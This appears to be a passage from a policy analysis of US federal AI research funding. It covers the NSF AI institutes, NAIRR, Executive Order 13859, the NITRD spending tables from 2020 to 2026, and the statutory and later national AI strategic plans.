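Seven more institutes followed in 2023 for $140 million, bringing the total investment close to half a billion dollars, according to Scientific Computing World's *NSF announces seven new National AI Research Institutes*. In 2025 NSF, Capital One and Intel put $100 million into five institutes and a central hub. Three of the five were renewals from the first cohort and were in a second phase of work by 2026. The hub, AIVO, counts 29 institutes in the network. By then NSF was linking the program to a newer policy, the White House's AI Action Plan. The announced totals combine federal and company money, so they don't show how much the companies paid.

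### The National AI Research Resource

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data, AI models and training that their own institutions may not have. NSF launched it in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. At one point NSF counted 12 federal agencies and 27 outside partners, including NVIDIA, OpenAI and Microsoft.

The pilot continued past its planned end in January 2026. That September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center for a permanent operations center, which will coordinate the partners, run a single portal and support users. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot had served about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states. The award pays for coordination and support, so researchers will still depend on the computing that agencies, universities and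 companies provide.

Government Executive (2026) describes NAIRR as becoming a permanent part of NSF's research infrastructure. NAIRR still had no basis in law that September, when MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, noted that a bipartisan group of senators had reintroduced a bill to establish it formally.

NAIRR closely matches the plan's category of shared infrastructure, but this is weak evidence that the plan influenced it. NAIRR began more than four years after the update, and NSF does not mention the plan in its announcement of the operations center. It is safer to conclude only that Strategy 8 described a need that persisted.

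### Targets, money and conflicts of interest

Strategy 8 sets no targets, so there is no way to tell whether 29 institutes or 27 outside partners is more or less than hoped. Like the rest of the plan, it has no budget.

The plan's lack of rules on conflicts of interest is harder to excuse, because a rule for agencies that accept company money would concern the research itself and so fall within the plan's limits. Without one, NSF had to work out its own. Its 2019 call with Amazon placed no restrictions on who could lead a project. By the third round, NSF (2021) barred people from taking part as Amazon employees or consultants, and admitted them only if their main appointment was elsewhere.

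NAIRR raises the same problem in a different form. One of its aims is to make AI easier to interpret, more secure and more trustworthy, so some users may want to study models from the companies that supply NAIRR. A researcher who relies on a company for access to a model has more to lose by publishing unfavorable findings about that model than one who relies only on NSF.

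## Executive Order 13859, the budget and the later plans

The closest thing to a budget for the 2019 update is in Executive Order 13859, which President Trump signed on 11 February 2019 to launch the American AI Initiative. The administration had asked for the update about six months earlier, so the order did not commission it. The text of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), never mentions the plan, though the update opens with the order and quotes it in six of its eight strategies.

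Executive Order 13859 requires agencies to prioritize AI research, and the plan sets out which areas of research to focus on. The order also puts the Select Committee, which oversees the plan, in charge of coordinating the Initiative.

### Where the order and the plan meet

| Clauses of the order | Subject | Strategy | Clauses that the drafters quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4(a), 4(b) | AI as a priority in agencies' research budgets | 1. Long-term research | 4(a) |
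| 1(d) | Public trust, civil liberties and privacy | 3. Ethical, legal and societal implications | 1(d) |
| 5 | Researchers' access to federal data, models and computing | 5. Shared data and environments | 5(a), 5(b), 5(c) |
| 6(d) | A federal plan for technical standards | 6. Standards and benchmarks | 6(d) |
| 7 | AI in federal fellowships and training | 7. Research workforce | 7(a) |
| 2(a), 4(c) | Investment and collaboration with outside partners | 8. Public-private partnerships | 2(a) |

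The 2019 plan quotes section 4(a) of Executive Order 13859, which requires agency heads to "consider" AI a research priority, but omits section 4(b), the order's strongest clause on money, which requires them to budget for it. The plan itself assigns no money, which was some reason to leave the clause out, but including it would have supported the case for sustained funding in Strategy 1.

The update could quote only the order's instructions, since most of the results were still to come. It appeared 130 days after the order was signed, and the standards plan, the report on cloud computing and the guidance on regulation were due within 180 days of the signing.

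The boxes for Strategy 2, on people and AI working together, and Strategy 4, on safety, contain nothing from the order. This is unsurprising for Strategy 2, because the order deals with training workers and barely touches on how people and AI systems should share a task. The order has more material that the safety box could have used. One of its principles is to "reduce barriers to the safe testing and deployment of AI technologies", and one of its objectives is to ensure that technical standards "minimize vulnerability to attacks from malicious actors".

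Neither passage calls for safety research, however. The stated purpose of the first is to create new industries and help existing ones adopt AI. An official could act on it by approving tests faster, without funding research into what makes a test safe. The second is closer to the Strategy 4 box, which is mostly about attackers. But the passage's objective depends on research that the order does not call for, because a standard can only require known defences, and the National Science and Technology Council concedes in that box that solutions remain elusive.

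This is not evidence that the administration opposed such research. The order defines AI spending broadly, so an agency could count safety work towards the priority, but it could also comply without doing any. Of the two documents, only the plan makes safety research a federal priority, and the plan cannot require an agency to fund it.

Section 6(a) of the order has no counterpart in the plan. It required the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to issue guidance for agencies on regulating AI in the industries they oversee, including ways to reduce barriers to its use. This task is close to the eighth strategy that Hagemann proposed in 2018. By the time the update appeared, the President had assigned much of that work to OMB.

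### How the order handles money

The budget procedure in section 4 has four steps, which agencies repeat each year:

1. The head of an agency that performs or funds AI research takes the priority into account when preparing its budget proposal, as far as it suits the agency's mission.
2. The agency must "budget an amount for AI R&D that is appropriate for this prioritization". The order has no minimum or formula, so the agency largely judges for itself what is appropriate.
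3. The President sends the budget request to Congress. The agency then reports its plans for AI research to the directors of OMB and OSTP through NITRD.
4. Congress passes the agency's appropriations. Within 90 days, the agency names the programs to which the priority applies and estimates how much it will spend on each.

An agency that already has $50 million of machine learning research under way and considers that amount appropriate, for example, can comply with the order by naming those programs and reporting the amount, without spending more. The reports also arrive too late to change the request for the same year. They are more useful over several years, because OMB can compare one year's figures with the previous year's when it prepares the next budget.

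The order adds no money either. It applies "subject to the availability of appropriations", and only Congress can appropriate funds. It did partly provide the tracking that MITRE had wanted in 2018, by requiring agencies to report what they spent on AI, though not what that spending achieved.

### The criticism in 2019

The first reactions focused mainly on the lack of money. Fortune's *Trump's Artificial Intelligence Initiative Needs to Show Us the Money* (2019) quoted Daniel Castro, director of the Center for Data Innovation, who welcomed the order but thought the administration "should ask Congress for significant funding increases". He argued that moving existing funds around would not make the initiative transformative. CIO Dive (2019) reported that he also wanted light regulation, wider use of AI inside government and no restrictions on AI exports. Cornillie's *Trump Issues an American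 AI Initiative That's Short on Details, Funding* reported that Amir Husain, head of the Texas AI company SparkCognition, asked more bluntly what exactly the strategy was.

A senior administration official replied that money was a matter for Congress, according to Business Insider's *President Trump orders all hands on deck to keep the US ahead*. That is true, but it doesn't answer Castro, who knew that Congress controlled the money. He wanted the President to ask for more of it, which a President can do in the annual budget request.

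Gregory Allen of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, offered a better defence of the order in the same article. He read it as a demand that agencies tell the White House what they would do about AI and what resources they needed. On this reading, the order was a first step towards a larger request and should be judged by whether that request followed.

With its budget for fiscal 2021, the White House announced that it was delivering on Executive Order 13859. DARPA would invest $459 million in AI research, $50 million more than the year before, and the budget of the Defense Department's Joint AI Center would rise from $242 million to $290 million. The request for civilian agencies rose by more than half. When the first civilian total, about $1 billion, came out in September 2019, the experts consulted for *U.S. Looks to Boost Non-Military AI Research* (Radu, 2019) doubted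 that it was enough to keep the United States ahead of China.

### What agencies reported spending

That total came from the National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD Supplement to the President's FY2020 Budget* (2019), the first edition of NITRD's annual report to include AI spending by agency. The total covered one year and left out defence. Defence agencies did not release details of their AI budgets, according to Federal Budget IQ (2019), although Michael Kratsios put their spending at nearly $1 billion in a speech that month.

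NITRD's AI series begins in fiscal 2019, so it has no figure for 2018. Stanford's *AI Index* offers a rough substitute. According to MeriTalk, the index put civilian AI research at $1.7 billion in fiscal 2022, more than 200 percent above its starting point, which implies a starting figure of less than $600 million.

The table gives NITRD's totals in millions of dollars.

| Fiscal year | Request | Enacted or estimated | Actual | Coverage |
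|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 973.5 | about 1,118 | – | Civilian agencies |
| 2021 | 1,502.5 | – | – | Civilian agencies |
| 2022 | – | – | 2,914 | Some defence research included |
| 2023 | – | 2,949 | 3,122 | Some defence research included |
| 2024 | 3,086 | 2,978 | 3,911 | Some defence research included; "actual" includes supplemental funds |
| 2025 | 3,316 | 4,191 | – | Some defence research included; estimate includes supplemental funds |
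| 2026 | 2,823 | – | – | Some defence research included |

The enacted figure for 2020 follows from the percentage increases in NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*. The figures for 2022 to 2024 come from NITRD's later budget tables, and the newest ones come from the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Each total from 2021 onwards includes programs mainly about AI and the AI share of programs mainly about something else, such as robotics or data management.

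Changes in what NITRD counts account for some of the table's nearly fourfold growth in federal AI research between 2020 and 2025. The largest change came with the supplement for fiscal 2023, which newly reported the Defense Department's AI research, according to GovWin IQ's *AI R&D in the FY 2023 NITRD Budget Supplement*. NITRD's website continued to describe the series as "nondefense" while listing several Defense Department offices among the contributors.

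The figures for 2024 are also odd. Agencies' actual spending was 31 percent above the enacted amount, compared with 6 percent the year before. Supplemental funds explain a little of this. Spending outside the main AI programs, where agencies have to estimate how much of a program counts as AI, rose fastest, by about 41 percent. Agencies may well have become more generous in their estimates.

Some of the growth is probably real. Excluding the Defense Department, the total rose from $1.1 billion enacted for 2020 to about $3.1 billion for 2024. It is much harder to say how much of this the order caused, because AI became more useful to almost every agency in those years and Congress passed its own AI legislation. The order's role in producing the figures themselves is clearer, since NITRD says it began collecting them in response.

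The request for 2026 is about a third below the estimate for 2025. NSF and the National Institutes of Health account for roughly two-thirds of the fall. The White House attributes the cuts across computing research to savings and to agencies' tendency to spend more than they request in high-priority areas. The President also proposed wider cuts, but Congress gave more than he had requested to all five agencies covered in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding*, so actual AI spending in 2026 may also be higher than the request.

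None of these figures shows how much went to safety, so the budget cannot be used to check whether agencies followed the plan on safety. NITRD says its accounting is aligned with the strategies in the 2019 update, but its tables sort the money by agency and by field of computing. Research on how an attacker could exploit flaws in an AI system's goals would naturally fall under Strategy 4, but the tables put it in the same column as machine vision and specialised chips.

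### How far agencies carried out the order

NITRD's progress report for 2016–2019 sorts agencies' work by strategy and then by sector. Its three main messages are that federal investment is broad, that the country benefits from having many agencies with different missions, and that the research has produced important breakthroughs. But the report has limited value as a test of the order or the update. Most of the period came before both, so the report sorts much of the research into strategies after the fact.

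The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal measurement agency, finished its standards plan in August 2019, meeting the order's deadline. OMB issued the final guidance on regulation in November 2020, about fifteen months late.

The most thorough outside review of whether agencies carried out the order is *Implementation Challenges to Three Pillars of America's AI Strategy* (2022), by Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho of Stanford University. They examined Executive Order 13859, a later order on the government's own use of AI, and the AI in Government Act. They could confirm from public information that agencies had met fewer than 40 percent of 45 requirements. Section 6(c) of Executive Order 13859 required regulators to submit plans to OMB, but 88 percent of the regulators examined had not published one.

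Officials may have met some requirements without public confirmation. For example, the order let them classify the action plan on protecting American technology and did not require them to publish their reports to the President. But the poor result on regulators' plans fits the design of the order, which sets deadlines without penalties for missing them and bars outsiders from enforcing it in court.

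### The plan becomes a legal duty

Congress gave the strategic plan a basis in law through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which took effect on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The act requires a strategic plan for AI within two years and an update at least every three years after that. The plan must include goals, priorities and metrics for evaluating what agencies do, and the requirement for metrics is close to what MITRE had asked for.

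The act also required spending reports. NITRD (2021) was the first supplement to cover the new initiative, and from then on NITRD reported federal funding for the National AI Research Institutes separately. This funding was $118.5 million in fiscal 2023.

In early 2022, through NITRD's *Request for Information* (2022), OSTP invited comments by 4 March on how to revise the plan. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, called on the government to measure the results of its research. MITRE, which has a very different view of government, had made much the same complaint, and by 2022 the law supported it.

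The White House released the next plan in May 2023, almost five months after the statutory deadline. It kept all eight strategies and added a ninth, on a principled and coordinated approach to international collaboration in AI research. The 2019 update had mentioned cooperation with allies in its introduction and its section on partnerships, but had not made it a separate priority. The 2023 plan also rewrote much of the older text.

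After President Trump returned to office, the government asked for comments on a replacement plan in April 2025 and gave the public thirty days to respond. That July, the White House's AI Action Plan described the new strategic plan as forthcoming and called for it to prioritize basic advances in interpretability (understanding how a system reaches its results), control and robustness. This endorsed safety research more clearly than anything in the 2019 order.

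The new plan had apparently not appeared by May 2026, when the update required by law was due. The National Science and Technology Council's budget supplement of that month cites the Action Plan as the source of its AI priorities and mentions no strategic plan, although a finished one would have been the obvious document to cite. This evidence is indirect and does not cover the rest of the year, but there was no clear sign of the new plan by early December 2026.

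The supplement's six focus areas for AI research match Strategies 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 of the 2019 plan, in the same order: next-generation AI, collaboration between people and AI, security and resilience, datasets and testbeds, standards, and partnerships. Workforce training appears under a separate field of computing research. Strategy 3, on ethical, legal and societal implications, no longer has its own heading, though the collaboration area includes free speech, "American values" and reducing the risks of AI. The security area goes beyond defence against attackers to include research on making systems easier to interpret, control and steer.

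Executive Order 13859 appears to still be in force. AGORA's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence (EO 13859)* (2019), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the order as enacted and notes no revocation, though such a database can miss changes. Revoking the order would matter less now than in 2019, because the 2020 act requires both the spending reports and the strategic plan, and only Congress can repeal that act.
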